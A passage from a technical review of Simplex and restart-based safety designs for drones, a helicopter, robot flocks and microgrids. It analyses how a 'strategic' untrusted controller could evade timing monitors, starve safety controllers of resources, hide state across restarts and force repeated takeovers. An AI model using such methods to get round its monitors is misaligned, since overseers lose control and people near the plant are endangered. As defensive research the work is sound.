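The 5.7 µs is how soon the FPGA detects that the code has changed, while the 100 ms is how long the pendulum took to get from normal operation to the takeover boundary. A controller that pushed less hard would have taken longer to get there, and one that stayed well inside the recoverable region would never have triggered a takeover. Simplex is meant to work this way, since it was designed to protect the plant rather than to find intruders.

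Mohan and colleagues conclude in the 2013 version that the pendulum stays safe even if an attacker gains full administrative access to the PC and evades every other check. The experiment tested only the most violent attack available, so the wider claim relies on the induction proof and on the attacker being unable to reach the FPGA. The design assumes that only authorised engineers have access to the FPGA, that nobody updates the system remotely, and that the final version uses a chip that can't be reprogrammed while running.

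The timing monitor does have advantages over the physical check alone. It can hand over control while the pendulum is still near its normal position, where the safety controller has plenty of room, and it can alert the operators that someone has changed the code. It may also catch an intruder who aims to cause a kind of damage that the decision module doesn't measure. The team admit that the physical check would let such damage through.

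### What the timing monitor misses

The simulated malware always added work, which is the easiest case for a monitor that measures duration. If an intruder reverses a sign or changes a stored number, the code takes as long as before, but the controller may behave completely differently. An iteration that normally takes 4.8 µs could also grow by 0.9 µs and still finish inside the accepted window, so the claim that S3A would catch any change of 0.6 µs seems slightly optimistic.

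Mohan and colleagues argue that an intruder would have to imitate every side channel the FPGA monitors, and that each additional channel makes this harder. That seems right for malware that arrives after the system is running. They concede that if the PC reported its own instruction count, an intruder could record normal values and replay them. Their solution is to let the FPGA read the counter directly.

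The engineers obtain the normal timing band by measuring the controller itself. If the controller was strategic from the start, its behavior during those measurements defines the band, so it has no other controller's timing to imitate.

Learned controllers are also hard to monitor by timing. A neural network of fixed size performs much the same calculations whatever its output, so its run time would reveal almost nothing about that output. A controller that searches longer in difficult situations has a variable run time. The window would have to accommodate its longest search, which would leave plenty of time for other work during a short one. S3A assumes simple periodic tasks without complicated branching or unbounded loops. For code with some variation, Mohan and colleagues suggest having the program send the FPGA a message identifying the branch it took, but those messages come from the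 computer that may be compromised.

S3A's timing monitor also makes it easier for a strategic controller to cause a takeover, because the controller can run late instead of steering the plant to the boundary, as it must in ordinary Simplex.

The safety controller may also take over by accident. A few iterations in the trial took far longer than the rest because of congestion on the link between the PC and the FPGA, even though the team had disabled interrupts and switched off a neighbouring processor core. At 50 Hz, 100,000 iterations take 33 minutes, so if such delays were equally common in operation, the safety controller would take over unnecessarily several times an hour. Mohan and colleagues expect proper real-time hardware to remove or at least limit these delays.

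Upgrades also become harder, although Simplex was invented to make them easy. Each new version of the advanced controller needs a new timing profile on the FPGA, so every upgrade changes part of the trusted base. The paper proposes a restricted update procedure that can't alter the safety controller or the decision module.

If the controller was strategic from the start, S3A protects the plant only through the physical check. The separate hardware matters because it keeps that check out of the controller's reach.

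### Attack-Resilient Simplex on a drone

Small drones have little capacity for extra hardware, so some designers isolate the trusted parts on a shared computer instead. *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System*, from the University of Illinois, describes a design with two environments on one multicore processor. Ordinary flight software runs in the normal environment, and the secure environment contains only what is needed to keep control of the vehicle.

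In *VirtualDrone*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2017) built this design on a quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. The advanced controller runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The safety controller and the monitor run directly on the host. They assume an intruder who knows the configuration and has full control inside the virtual machine but cannot break out of it.

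The virtual machine has no access to the real sensors and motors. The host reads each sensor, sends a copy of the reading to the virtual machine and receives motor commands in return. With direct access, an intruder could change a sensor's settings or keep it so busy that the safety controller couldn't use it. The host also withholds some information, such as the strength of the radio signal, which an intruder could use to locate the ground station. Withholding information may be a useful precaution against any controller that plans, since the controller can't use what it never receives.

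In the first test, malware killed the flight controller in mid-air. A common way to detect this is a heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is still running, but an intruder could kill the program and keep sending the signal. Yoon and colleagues instead monitor how far the drone's rotation differs from what the safety controller would command. The drone flew without control for about 300 ms before this error triggered the switch to the safety controller, which stabilised it. In a second test, someone changed one controller setting to 180 times its original value. The drone became unstable at once, and the safety controller recovered it. A timing monitor might well have failed to detect a change like this.

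These tests are better evidence for the isolation and the switch than for the recovery. Yoon and colleagues chose the error thresholds from flights in which a pilot made extreme movements, not by computing a recoverable region, and they note that lower thresholds would make recovery easier but could cause more false alarms. Their safety controller was the default controller of the same open-source autopilot that ran in the virtual machine, and they say a finished product would need a high-assurance one. Losing control for 300 ms is also much more dangerous beside a wall than in open air, and a strategic controller can choose where it happens.

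A check on rotation can't stop a drone from flying smoothly to the wrong place. In another test, malware disabled the autopilot's *geo-fence*, which keeps the drone out of no-fly zones, and sent the drone into one. Yoon and colleagues moved the geo-fence to the host, where the malware can't disable it, so the host can take over and fly the drone home.

The host also checks the position the virtual machine reports to the ground station, so a hijacked controller can't easily mislead the operators. The operators can also order a takeover by radio. Because an attacker might send the same order, the team recommend allowing only orders that create no safety hazard. In their design, the most an attacker can do with such an order is make the drone fly home.

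### Starving the safety controller

An advanced controller that shares a computer with the trusted parts can interfere with them without altering their code. If it uses up the processor time, memory bandwidth or communication channel that they need, they may respond too late. In the car example, a switch that came 0.1 s late caused a crash even with good brakes. A controller that can exhaust these resources can deliberately cause such a delay when the plant is already near the edge of the recoverable region.

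Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, designed a drone system to prevent this. It runs the advanced controller in a container, which isolates a group of programs but, unlike a virtual machine, shares the host's operating-system kernel. The safety controller and the monitor run outside the container. The attacker may run any program inside the container but can't escape from it. The design limits three resources:

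- **Processor time.** The container can use only one of the four processor cores, and its programs can't raise their own priority above that of the safety controller.
- **Memory bandwidth.** Limiting how much memory the container occupies isn't enough, because a program that reads and writes a small area very rapidly can slow memory access for every core. A tool called MemGuard counts each core's memory accesses over short periods and blocks a core that has used up its allowance until the next period begins.
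- **Communication.** The container exchanges data with the host over a restricted internal network. The host limits the rate of messages and switches to the safety controller if the container's commands stop arriving or the errors in the drone's attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw) grow too large.

The memory test shows most clearly why the limits matter. Chen and colleagues ran a single program in the container, one that used as much memory bandwidth as it could. With MemGuard off, the drone drifted and soon crashed. No flight controller was running in the container, so the safety controller on the host must have been flying the drone, as it would after a takeover. The drone crashed because the safety controller couldn't get the resources it needed. With MemGuard on, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied.

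In a second test, a program flooded the host with messages through the port that normally receives motor commands. The drone flew in widening circles until it triggered the attitude check. The host then stopped accepting input from the container, and the safety controller steadied the drone. In a third test, the attacker killed the advanced controller, and the host detected that commands had stopped arriving and successfully switched to the safety controller. But this rule only checks that commands keep arriving on time, so an attacker could satisfy it by sending useless ones. The attitude check would then have to detect the problem.

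The memory allowance is a worst-case bound, like the assumed braking in the car example. Chen and colleagues set it high enough for the advanced controller to run normally, but a strategic controller can choose when to use all of it. The wobble with MemGuard switched on suggests that even permitted use can disturb the flight. An advanced controller built around a large neural network might need a much bigger allowance, leaving less for the safety controller. To restore the guarantee, engineers would have to prove that the safety controller meets its deadlines even when the container uses its whole allowance. Chen and colleagues leave that proof to future work.

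### Choosing a barrier

| Design | Where the trusted parts run | What must keep the intruder out | What triggers a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3A (Mohan and colleagues) | Separate FPGA | A chip that the PC can't reprogram | Pendulum near its boundary, or abnormal run time |
| Attack-Resilient Simplex (Yoon and colleagues) | Host system on a shared computer | The virtual machine | Rotation errors, entry into a no-fly zone, or an order from the ground |
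| Container framework (Chen and colleagues) | Host system on a shared computer | The container and the shared kernel | Attitude errors, or missing commands |

The FPGA gives the best protection against resource exhaustion because it has its own circuits and memory. If the PC floods its link to the FPGA, the PC's own timing messages will probably arrive late, and the safety controller will take over. Yoon and colleagues give the virtual machine its own processor core but don't describe any limit on memory bandwidth, so their design may be vulnerable to the attack that crashed the drone in the container test.

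Chen and colleagues prefer containers partly because virtual machines slow the computer down. They measured the four cores as idle 95 to 99 per cent of the time with a container running, almost the same as with nothing running, but only 77 to 86 per cent with a virtual machine. Their virtual machine emulated an older type of processor, whereas Yoon and colleagues used hardware support for virtualisation, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

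The saving requires a larger trusted base, because a flaw in the shared kernel could let an intruder out of the container. Both drone teams recommend a formally verified operating system for the host, but both prototypes ran on ordinary Linux. Chen and colleagues explain that no existing autopilot hardware worked with a verified operating system.

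## A helicopter whose computer is restarted before an attacker can crash it

S3A and the drone designs all rely on a barrier that an intruder must never cross. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a design that assumes the intruder does cross it. The intruder may control every program on the computer, including the operating system, and may act at the worst possible moment. The design restarts the computer before the intruder has time to damage the plant.

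Restarting the computer can work because reloading all the software from read-only memory removes whatever the attacker added, at least for a while. Physical systems also have inertia, so even an attacker with complete control of the actuators needs time to push the system from a safe state to an unsafe one.

The main test plant was a laboratory helicopter, which consists of two fans on an arm that can rise, tilt and travel around a stand. It must not tilt more than 45 degrees, and the fans must not hit the surface below.

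### One restart cycle

1. A timer sends a restart signal, and the computer reloads all its software from read-only memory. Until it has finished, the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received, which may have come from the intruder.
2. The *secure execution interval* begins. The network, serial and debugging connections stay closed, so the computer can communicate only with its sensors, its actuators and the timer. The safety controller runs 50 times a second, while another program works out how long the computer can safely run before the next restart. The advanced controller isn't running yet.
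3. If the program finds a safe time, it sends it to the timer. If the plant is too close to danger for any time to be safe, the interval continues, and the safety controller moves the plant away from the edge until a safe time exists.
4. The connections open, the safety controller stops and the advanced controller starts. From here on, the design treats the computer as compromised, until the timer runs out and the cycle begins again.

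The timer is a separate microcontroller. It accepts one value after each restart and then closes its link to the main computer, so an intruder who arrives in step 4 can't postpone the next restart.

Nothing checks the advanced controller's commands during step 4. An ordinary Simplex system switches to the safety controller when a state or command fails a test, but this one switches at a time fixed in advance, so the advanced controller can't trigger or delay the switch. It can still influence the next cycle, because the safety controller needs more time to recover the plant if the advanced controller leaves it closer to danger.

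### Three conditions for a safe restart time

The calculation in step 2 uses *reachable sets*. Let $\text{Reach}_{=T}(x, C)$ be the set of states the plant could be in exactly $T$ seconds after state $x$ under controller $C$, and let $\text{Reach}_{\le T}(x, C)$ be the set of states it could pass through up to that time. The model predicts the plant's path under the safety controller, $SC$. Nobody can predict what the untrusted controller, $UC$, will do, so its reachable set includes the result of every sequence of commands that the actuators allow.

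Let $S$ be the set of admissible states, $R$ the recoverable region, $\delta_r$ the time until the next restart and $T_r$ the time a reboot takes. The theorem of Abdi and colleagues states that the restart time is safe if, for some further period $T_\alpha$,

$$\text{Reach}_{\le \delta_r + T_r}(x, UC) \subseteq S,$$

$$\text{Reach}_{\le T_\alpha}\big(\text{Reach}_{=\delta_r + T_r}(x, UC), SC\big) \subseteq S,$$

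$$\text{Reach}_{= T_\alpha}\big(\text{Reach}_{=\delta_r + T_r}(x, UC), SC\big) \subseteq R.$$

In words, no commands can make the plant inadmissible before the reboot ends. Whatever state those commands leave it in, the safety controller then keeps it admissible for a further period $T_\alpha$, and the plant is in the recoverable region at the end of that period.

In the proof, the first two conditions rule out an inadmissible state before the reboot ends and during the next $T_\alpha$ seconds, and the definition of the recoverable region rules one out after that. The plant doesn't have to be in $R$ when the reboot ends, as long as the safety controller can bring it there safely. This allows some safe states that a conservative ellipsoid leaves out.

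Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s, 100 m from the wall. The worst an untrusted controller can do is accelerate at 3 m/s². After 1.67 s, the car has covered 37.5 m and is travelling at 25 m/s, so it needs all of the remaining 62.5 m to stop. The advanced controller's running time and the reboot must therefore fit into 1.67 s together. If the reboot takes 0.39 s, the controller can run for 1.28 s. If the reboot takes 10 s, the car would have to start 600 m from the wall to stop in time, even if the reboot began immediately.

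The worst command is obvious for the car but may not be for a helicopter that can rise, tilt and travel at once, so the program computes the whole reachable set. That set already includes the states an attacker could cause by waiting for the worst moment, even if the attacker behaves perfectly until the last instant and then leaves a violent command in the actuators for the length of the reboot.

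The program tries a candidate restart time, lengthens it if it passes the three conditions and shortens it if it fails. It then subtracts the time the search took. The result is valid even though the plant moved during the search, because the reachable set already covers the possible commands, including the safety controller's.

### The helicopter and the warehouse

Abdi and colleagues also applied the design to a simulated warehouse, whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30°C.

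| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Reboot time | 0.39 s | 10 s (assumed) |
| Average availability of the advanced controller | 64.3% | 99.9% |

*Availability* is the share of each cycle in which the advanced controller runs,

$$\frac{\delta_r}{\delta_r + T_s + T_r},$$

where $T_s$ is the length of the secure interval. Even in the helicopter's best state, and with no secure interval at all, this comes to only 76 per cent. (The warehouse figure looks slightly high, since the same sum for 6,235 s gives 99.84 per cent.)

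The averages give most weight to the states in which the plant normally operates, but a strategic controller has no reason to stay in them. If the helicopter is already moving towards the surface, its safe restart time is much shorter, and in some low positions the safety controller can no longer prevent a crash. The three conditions keep the plant out of those positions, but a controller that always flies low will have lower availability than the averages in the table.

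Abdi and colleagues tried three attacks on the real helicopter. The first killed the advanced controller at a random moment, and the second replaced the sensor readings inside the software with false ones. The helicopter never hit the surface in either attack, although false readings slowed its progress more the earlier they began. The third attack switched off the fans the moment the secure interval ended, and the helicopter again stayed safe. In the warehouse simulation, it was 45°C outside, and an attacker turned on both heaters immediately after the secure interval. The computer restarted before the room passed 30°C, and the safety controller cooled the room back down.

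The third attack has the worst possible timing, but apparently not the worst possible commands, although Abdi and colleagues call it the worst case. The fans can also push downwards, which would presumably bring the helicopter down faster than switching them off. The theorem covers an attack that uses this downward push, so there is no particular reason to expect a crash, but the experiment didn't test it.

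The test rig also relied on more trusted components than the design specified. The helicopter's sensor readings and motor voltages passed through an ordinary Linux PC, which the restarts didn't reset. An intruder on that PC could have given the safety controller false readings during the secure interval, when the design relies on them completely.

### Safe, but going nowhere

Under the third attack, the helicopter stayed safe but made no progress towards its destination. The attacker tried to crash it whenever it was operating normally, and each secure interval grew longer because the safety controller had to start from a worse position.

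The theorem does not guarantee progress. This may be tolerable in a building's heating system, where keeping the temperature in range is most of the job. It matters more for a delivery drone, or any plant that consumes something while it waits. A drone that only hovers eventually runs out of battery. If battery level isn't a state variable, every moment of that flight counts as admissible under the proof until the drone falls. Engineers can add battery level to the model, but then the safety controller must be able to land the drone, and a landing site must be within reach.

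An attacker can also disrupt only the few cycles that matter, so the operators would see a helicopter that usually works and is always safe.

### When the advanced controller is the attacker

Restarting removes an intruder because it reloads the software from read-only memory. Abdi and colleagues assume that this software may contain bugs but no malicious components. If the advanced controller was strategic from the start, every restart reloads the same strategic controller.

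*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (Chen, Hasan and Mohan, 2017) describes this threat. A flight computer often runs programs from several vendors, and one vendor could build malicious functions into its program. All three researchers also worked on the restart design, so they knew about this threat, which the design's assumptions exclude.

The assumption seems stronger than the theorem requires. The three conditions allow any commands between the end of the secure interval and the end of the reboot, whether an intruder or the original advanced controller issues them. Only the software that runs in the secure interval has to be clean: the boot program, the operating system, the drivers, the safety controller and the search for a restart time. In the published algorithm, the advanced controller starts only after the timer has been set. If none of its code can run earlier, and it can't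 alter the read-only memory, the timer, the sensors or the actuators, the theorem should hold for a strategic controller too.

That separation is easy to lose by accident. A vendor who supplies the advanced controller may also supply a sensor driver, which runs in the secure interval. A program may execute some of its own start-up code when the computer boots. Closing the network doesn't help in either case, because the attacker's code is already on the computer.

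Restarting is also less effective for controllers that learn, because they need writable storage for what they learn. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) describes the equivalent problem in cloud servers that restart regularly from read-only images. A compromised server can alter the permanent storage, and the fresh copy is compromised when it reads the altered data. A flight computer has the same weakness if it reloads a clean program and then reads settings learned before the restart. If those settings affect only the advanced controller, the plant should still be safe, but the restart no longer returns the controller to a known condition. If the safety controller or the restart search also reads them, the safety guarantee fails.

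A built-in strategic controller also has an advantage over an intruder, who must break in again after every restart. The controller is present from the moment each secure interval ends, so it could routinely carry out the attack that Abdi and colleagues treated as an extreme case.

Restarts erase the advanced controller's working memory, which should make long plans harder. But the controller could store information on the network, or perhaps in the helicopter's physical state. None of the safety constraints include the helicopter's angle around its stand, so the controller could use that angle to record something and read it after the restart, unless the safety controller had moved the arm in the meantime.

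### Restarts that come too late for a guarantee

Some plants would have to restart so often that their computers could never connect to a remote server. Abdi and colleagues suggest restarting these at fixed intervals anyway, without a guarantee. If $P(t)$ is the probability that an attacker does damage within time $t$ when there are no restarts, then the probability with a restart every $\delta_r$ seconds is

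$$\hat P(t) = \hat P(k\delta_r) + \big(1 - \hat P(k\delta_r)\big)\,P(t - k\delta_r),$$

where $k$ is the number of complete intervals so far. Only the first $\delta_r$ seconds of $P$ affect the result. If an attack nearly always takes longer than that, restarts help a great deal.

Restarts can also do harm. In one of the paper's examples, attacks tend to succeed about 30 or 350 seconds after the system starts. With a restart every 20 seconds, damage is more likely between roughly 100 and 380 seconds than without restarts. Each restart gives the attacker another early opportunity and cuts short the lull that would have followed.

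The formula treats every interval as a fresh attempt with the same odds, so a 1 per cent chance of damage in one interval becomes a 63 per cent chance over 100 intervals. But an attacker keeps what they learned before a restart, and someone who needed an hour to find a way in may need a second to use it again. To counter this, the helicopter's software changes the order and timing of its tasks after each restart, so that what the attacker learned in the last cycle is less useful in the next. Chen, Hasan and Mohan show that a program with the lowest priority on a computer could reconstruct when the other tasks ran, with up to 99 per cent success if those tasks always took the same time. Randomisation makes a break-in harder to repeat, but it doesn't hinder a controller that already has access.

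### Restart times computed in advance

The helicopter calculates its reachable sets while it flies. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, calculate them beforehand. They use the safety controller's ellipsoid as the safe set and place a smaller ellipsoid of the same shape inside it. The connections open only when the plant is in the inner set, and the computer restarts before any commands could take the plant from there out of the safe set. If the plant is still in the inner set after a restart, the safety controller doesn't need to act.

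A simulated quadcopter, whose inner set was a tenth as wide as the safe set, had 0.37 s available. Reloading the software took 0.1 s of that, which left 0.27 s for the mission. Even this short window required protected hardware to limit the turning force for roll and pitch to about a fifteenth of what the safety controller could use, and for yaw to a hundredth. These limits slow an attacker down, but they restrict an honest advanced controller just as much.

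The quadcopter stayed within its safe set in every simulated attack, including one that turned off all the propellers. Romagnoli and colleagues claim that missions will succeed only if attacks aren't persistent, which fits the quadcopter's failure to make progress. Their calculation assumed that the controller could measure the state exactly and that nothing disturbed the aircraft, and they left relaxing these assumptions to future work.

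A restart can't supply information that didn't exist when the engineers wrote the read-only memory. In *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018), the craft receives new route points during the mission, possibly over an insecure connection. The design therefore authenticates each point and adds a rule for when to switch to the next. Authentication confirms who sent a point, so it offers little protection if the sender is itself strategic.

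### One timing model for restarts, spare controllers and Simplex

BFT++, another design for recovering from attacks, runs several controllers with deliberately varied software, so that an attack that takes over one will probably crash another. The crash triggers a repair from a backup controller, which works on delayed inputs and so hasn't yet received the malicious ones. YOLO, short for "You Only Live Once", periodically restarts a single controller and has no safety controller, so it relies on the plant tolerating the interruptions.

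*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) combines all of these and Simplex in one model. The computer is always in one of a few conditions, such as normal, corrupted or restarting, and the analysis limits how long it may stay in each.

In the simplest version, a number $h$ measures how far the plant is from the edge of the safe set, and the plant starts with a margin of at least $c$. An attacker may have control for a time $\eta$, and the trusted controller then needs a time $\tau$ to restore the margin. The plant stays safe if

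$$\dot h \ge -\frac{c}{\eta} \ \text{ under every command,} \qquad \dot h \ge \frac{c}{\tau} \ \text{ under the trusted controller while } h < c,$$

provided that the trusted controller then keeps $h$ at $c$ or above and that successive attacks begin at least $\eta + \tau$ apart. Suppose a cold store can warm by at most 2°C an hour whatever its controller does, and its trusted controller can cool it by at least 1°C an hour. A margin of 4°C then covers two hours of malicious control and four hours of recovery.

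Many plants don't respond to commands this directly. A car's throttle changes its speed, and the speed then changes the gap to the car in front. For these, Al Maruf and colleagues bound the gap with the formula for constant acceleration,

$$h(t) \ge c_0 + c_1 t + \tfrac{1}{2} s t^2,$$

where $c_0$ is the initial margin, $c_1$ is the rate at which it is growing when the attack starts, and $s$ is the worst acceleration of the gap that an attacker can force. The values at the end of one phase become the starting values for the next, and by the end of the cycle both the margin and its growth rate must be back where they started.

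Simplex is the special case in which $\eta$ is zero. The safety controller takes over instantly, so there is no period of unsupervised control and no need for a margin $c$. Real switches aren't instant, and the car needed a 3.22 m switching margin because its advanced controller ran unsupervised for a tenth of a second. Restart designs leave the controller unsupervised for seconds or hours and need correspondingly larger margins.

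The requirement that attacks be $\eta + \tau$ apart is a serious weakness if nothing enforces it, because the attacker decides when to attack. The helicopter and the quadcopter enforce it by keeping their connections closed and their advanced controllers off until the plant has recovered. BFT++ has no such interval and depends on the next attack coming late enough.

Al Maruf and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation of one car following another, with a control step of 0.1 s and a minimum gap of 2 units.

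| Design | What starts the recovery | Steps in each cycle | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFT++ | A crash caused by the attack | 2 corrupted, 2 repairing, 4 normal | 0.109 |
| YOLO | A timer | 5 corrupted, 5 restarting | 0.115 |
| Restart with a secure interval | A timer | 3 corrupted, 1 restarting, 1 under the safety controller | 0.132 |
| Restart after a crash | A crash caused by the attack | 3 corrupted, 1 restarting, 2 normal | 0.090 |
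| Simplex (random fault, no attacker) | The plant's state | Not applicable | 0.130 |

This was a mild test. The cars start 3 units apart, and the one in front accelerates steadily. Solving the paper's equations shows that if an attacker held the follower at full throttle forever, the gap would shrink by only about 0.43 before the leader pulled away, so it would stay well above 2 even with no defence. The table therefore compares how far each design limits a disturbance, and is little evidence of which would prevent a crash.

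The ranking would probably change if the advanced controller were strategic from the start. The designs that recover only after a crash do best in the table, but they depend on an attacker damaging the software while breaking in. A controller that is already in place doesn't need to exploit anything, so it can attack without causing the crash that triggers recovery. A timer goes off whether or not anything crashes, but YOLO's timer restarts the same strategic controller, with no trusted controller in between. In the simulation, the car was safe partly because it coasted and slowed down during each restart. If the throttle had held its last command, as the helicopter's motors do, the restarts would have prolonged the attack. Of the restart designs, only the one with a secure interval gives a trusted controller regular control of the plant.

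Al Maruf and colleagues conclude that Simplex, including S3A, is unsuitable for systems under cyber attack, but they simulate it only with random faults. Their conclusion is fair for the early software-only versions but seems too harsh for S3A, because an intruder can't reach its trusted parts. Simplex does lack a way to remove the intruder afterwards. It could be combined with restarts, so that separate hardware protects the plant continuously while restarts clean the main computer.

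Neither method would help against false sensor readings. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in such systems, lists sensor spoofing and timing faults as threats that Simplex does not address. The restart theorem and the unified framework both assume that no spoofing occurs.

Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022) present an earlier version of the framework in *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*. It lets the plant leave its preferred range as long as the accumulated penalty does not exceed a set maximum. They simulated a Boeing 747 whose yaw rate, the speed at which its nose swings sideways, should stay within a limit for the sake of passengers and baggage. An attack produced a penalty of 0.0038 with spare controllers and 0.0104 with restarts, which take longer. The maximum allowed was 0.02.

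The budget applies to each attack separately. In the simulation with spare controllers, a new attack could begin every 0.4 s, so repeated attacks could use up the budget 150 times a minute. That may be acceptable if the only harm is discomfort, but when damage accumulates, as with metal fatigue, limiting each attack does not limit the total.

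## Robot flocks and path followers: switching to the safety controller and back

A restart design returns control to the advanced controller on a schedule. Ordinary Simplex uses the plant's state to decide when to take control away (the *forward switch*) and when to return it (the *reverse switch*). A strategic controller can influence both decisions, because it steers the plant until the takeover and so determines the state from which the safety controller starts. It usually gets control back, so it can do this many times.

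### Two thresholds in a robot flock

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave every robot in a group its own advanced controller, safety controller and decision module. In their main example, no two robots may come closer than a distance $d_{\min}$. Each robot senses the positions and velocities of its neighbours but doesn't know what they will do next. For each neighbour, its decision module computes

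$$h = \sqrt{4a(d - d_{\min})} - c,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two robots, $c$ is the speed at which they are closing and $a$ is the hardest that either can brake. If both brake fully, they need a distance of $c^2/4a$ to stop closing, and $h$ is positive exactly when they have more room than that. The pair is then in its recoverable region.

The forward condition switches control from the advanced controller to the safety controller when $h < \lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is the most that $h$ could fall in one control period if both robots issued the worst possible commands, so it serves the same purpose as the braking car's switching margin. The reverse condition returns control only when $h > m\lambda$ for every neighbour, where $m > 1$.

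The reverse condition is stricter so that the controllers don't alternate at every step. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $m$ is 3, and the robot switches back to its advanced controller when $h$ is 3.1. Even the worst commands can only lower $h$ to 2.1 after one period and 1.1 after two, so the advanced controller runs for three full periods before the forward condition can apply again. If both thresholds were 1, it might run for only one.

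Mehmood and colleagues simulated a flock of 15 robots for 50 s. The advanced controller followed the Reynolds rules, a standard model of flocking in which each robot avoids close neighbours, heads for the middle of the group and matches its neighbours' velocities. With these rules alone, robots came too close several times before the flock settled at around 40 s. With Simplex on every robot and the same starting positions, no pair came too close and the flock settled at around 18 s. The robots spent an average of 2.47 per cent of the time under their safety controllers. In another simulation, four robots ignored one another while following way-points that put them on a collision course, and Simplex kept them apart for the whole 37 s.

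These advanced controllers took little care to avoid unsafe states, but their objectives did not involve the switching rule. The theorem, however, covers any advanced controller, and the forward condition as printed seems slightly too weak to support that. It multiplies the fastest rate at which $h$ could be falling at the start of the period by the length of the period, but that rate increases as the robots speed up and close in during the period.

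The problem can occur with the flock's own settings. The robots can accelerate or brake at 5, must stay at least 2 apart and update their commands every 0.1 s. Suppose two of them are 2.64 apart and closing at 2. The forward condition doesn't apply until they are 2.63 apart, so both advanced controllers stay active and accelerate the robots towards each other. One period later, the robots are 2.39 apart and closing at 3. They need 0.45 to stop but have only 0.39 before they reach the minimum separation, so they end up about 0.06 too close. The Reynolds rules push close robots apart, so the flock would rarely reach this state, but two strategic controllers could create it deliberately.

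Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, criticise the derivation of this kind of condition for ignoring the approximation error and lacking a proof. All four had worked on the flock paper. Their own forward condition checks the proposed command by predicting $h$ one period ahead and subtracting a proven bound on the error. They tested it on a simulated solar inverter in a microgrid, a small local power network, with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The switch came after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have passed its limit.

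### What repeated switching can achieve

Suppose the forward condition is correct, there is one recoverable region $R$, and the safety controller's command depends only on the plant's current state. Then no pattern of switching, however frequent, can take the plant out of $R$, because the induction behind the Simplex guarantee doesn't depend on which controller acted in the previous period. That is why Damare and colleagues could choose their reverse condition by a rule of thumb, on the grounds that it doesn't affect safety.

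The value of $m$ affects how much a strategic controller can disrupt. With $m$ set to 2, 3 and 4, the safety controller in the simplest microgrid kept control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 steps of 3.2 ms after each takeover. If a strategic controller could force another takeover $m$ steps after each return, there would be about 35 takeovers a second with $m = 2$ and 16 with $m = 4$. In either case, the safety controller would be in charge roughly four-fifths of the time. A larger $m$ therefore reduces wear from switching, but it may not restore much of the lost performance.

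Even an advanced controller that does not act strategically can cause such a cycle. In the microgrid that Mehmood and colleagues simulated, the voltage rose towards its limit, the safety controller took over and lowered it, and the lower voltage triggered the switch back to the advanced controller. The voltage jumped whenever control switched but never left its permitted range. On a robot, similar jumps would cause jerky motion and wear out the gears.

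In a flock, a strategic controller can also cause these problems for other robots. Because $h$ measures the distance between two robots, a robot that moves too close to a neighbour normally triggers both safety controllers, and the neighbour's then tries to increase the distance. By choosing which side to approach from each time, a strategic robot could probably push its neighbour off course while every pair stays safe.

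### Safety controllers that mustn't be interrupted

The induction for $R$ fails if the safety controller has a memory that the decision module doesn't check. Many controllers add up past errors to correct a steady drift. From the same plant state, such a controller may work well when the sum is zero but overshoot badly when it is large. If the sum keeps growing while the advanced controller is in charge, a strategic controller can build it up before forcing a takeover. Engineers can reset the memory at every takeover, or treat it as part of the state and prove the recoverable region for the plant and memory together.

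A recovery manoeuvre that is safe only if completed causes a similar problem. Partway through, the plant may be able to finish the manoeuvre but not to start it again, as when an aircraft is still pulling out of a dive. If the decision module returns control to the advanced controller at that point, the safety controller may no longer be able to recover the plant.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) solves this by having the decision module store a complete recovery. At each step, the safety controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the advanced controller's next command and then brings the plant to safety. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it keeps the plant safe forever. Otherwise, it continues with the stored sequence. The advanced controller can therefore interrupt a recovery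 only when another complete one is ready. The safety controller doesn't have to be verified, because the decision module checks every sequence it proposes.

In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the decision module rejected the proposed sequence 10 times. Every robot reached its target, and the smallest separation was 1.724, above the minimum of 1.7.

The check can still pass an unsafe sequence. For these robots, a sequence passes if they keep their distance while it runs and the straight paths they follow afterwards don't cross. But two robots that pass each other in opposite directions on parallel paths 1 unit apart come closer than 1.7, even though their paths never cross. The safety controller in the simulation makes this unlikely because it sends the robots outwards from the centre, but the proof is supposed to hold whatever the two controllers propose. Testing the smallest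 future distance between robots would fix this.

### Dwell time

Designers sometimes use several safety controllers, each with its own recoverable region. The plant may become unsafe if control passes to one whose region doesn't contain the current state. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) considers only controllers whose regions do contain it. The plant then stays safe because whichever controller is active keeps it inside that controller's region.

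The plant may still not recover, because switching between two stable systems can produce an unstable one. *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems* (Ponce, Carmona and colleagues) mentions this as a known fact, and a constructed example shows how it happens. Controller A changes the state $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$, and controller B changes it to $(0, 2x)$. Either controller, used twice in a row, brings any state to zero. But if they alternate from $(1, 0)$, starting with B, the state goes to $(0, 2)$, $(4, 0)$, $(0, 8)$ and $(16, 0)$, doubling in size at each step.

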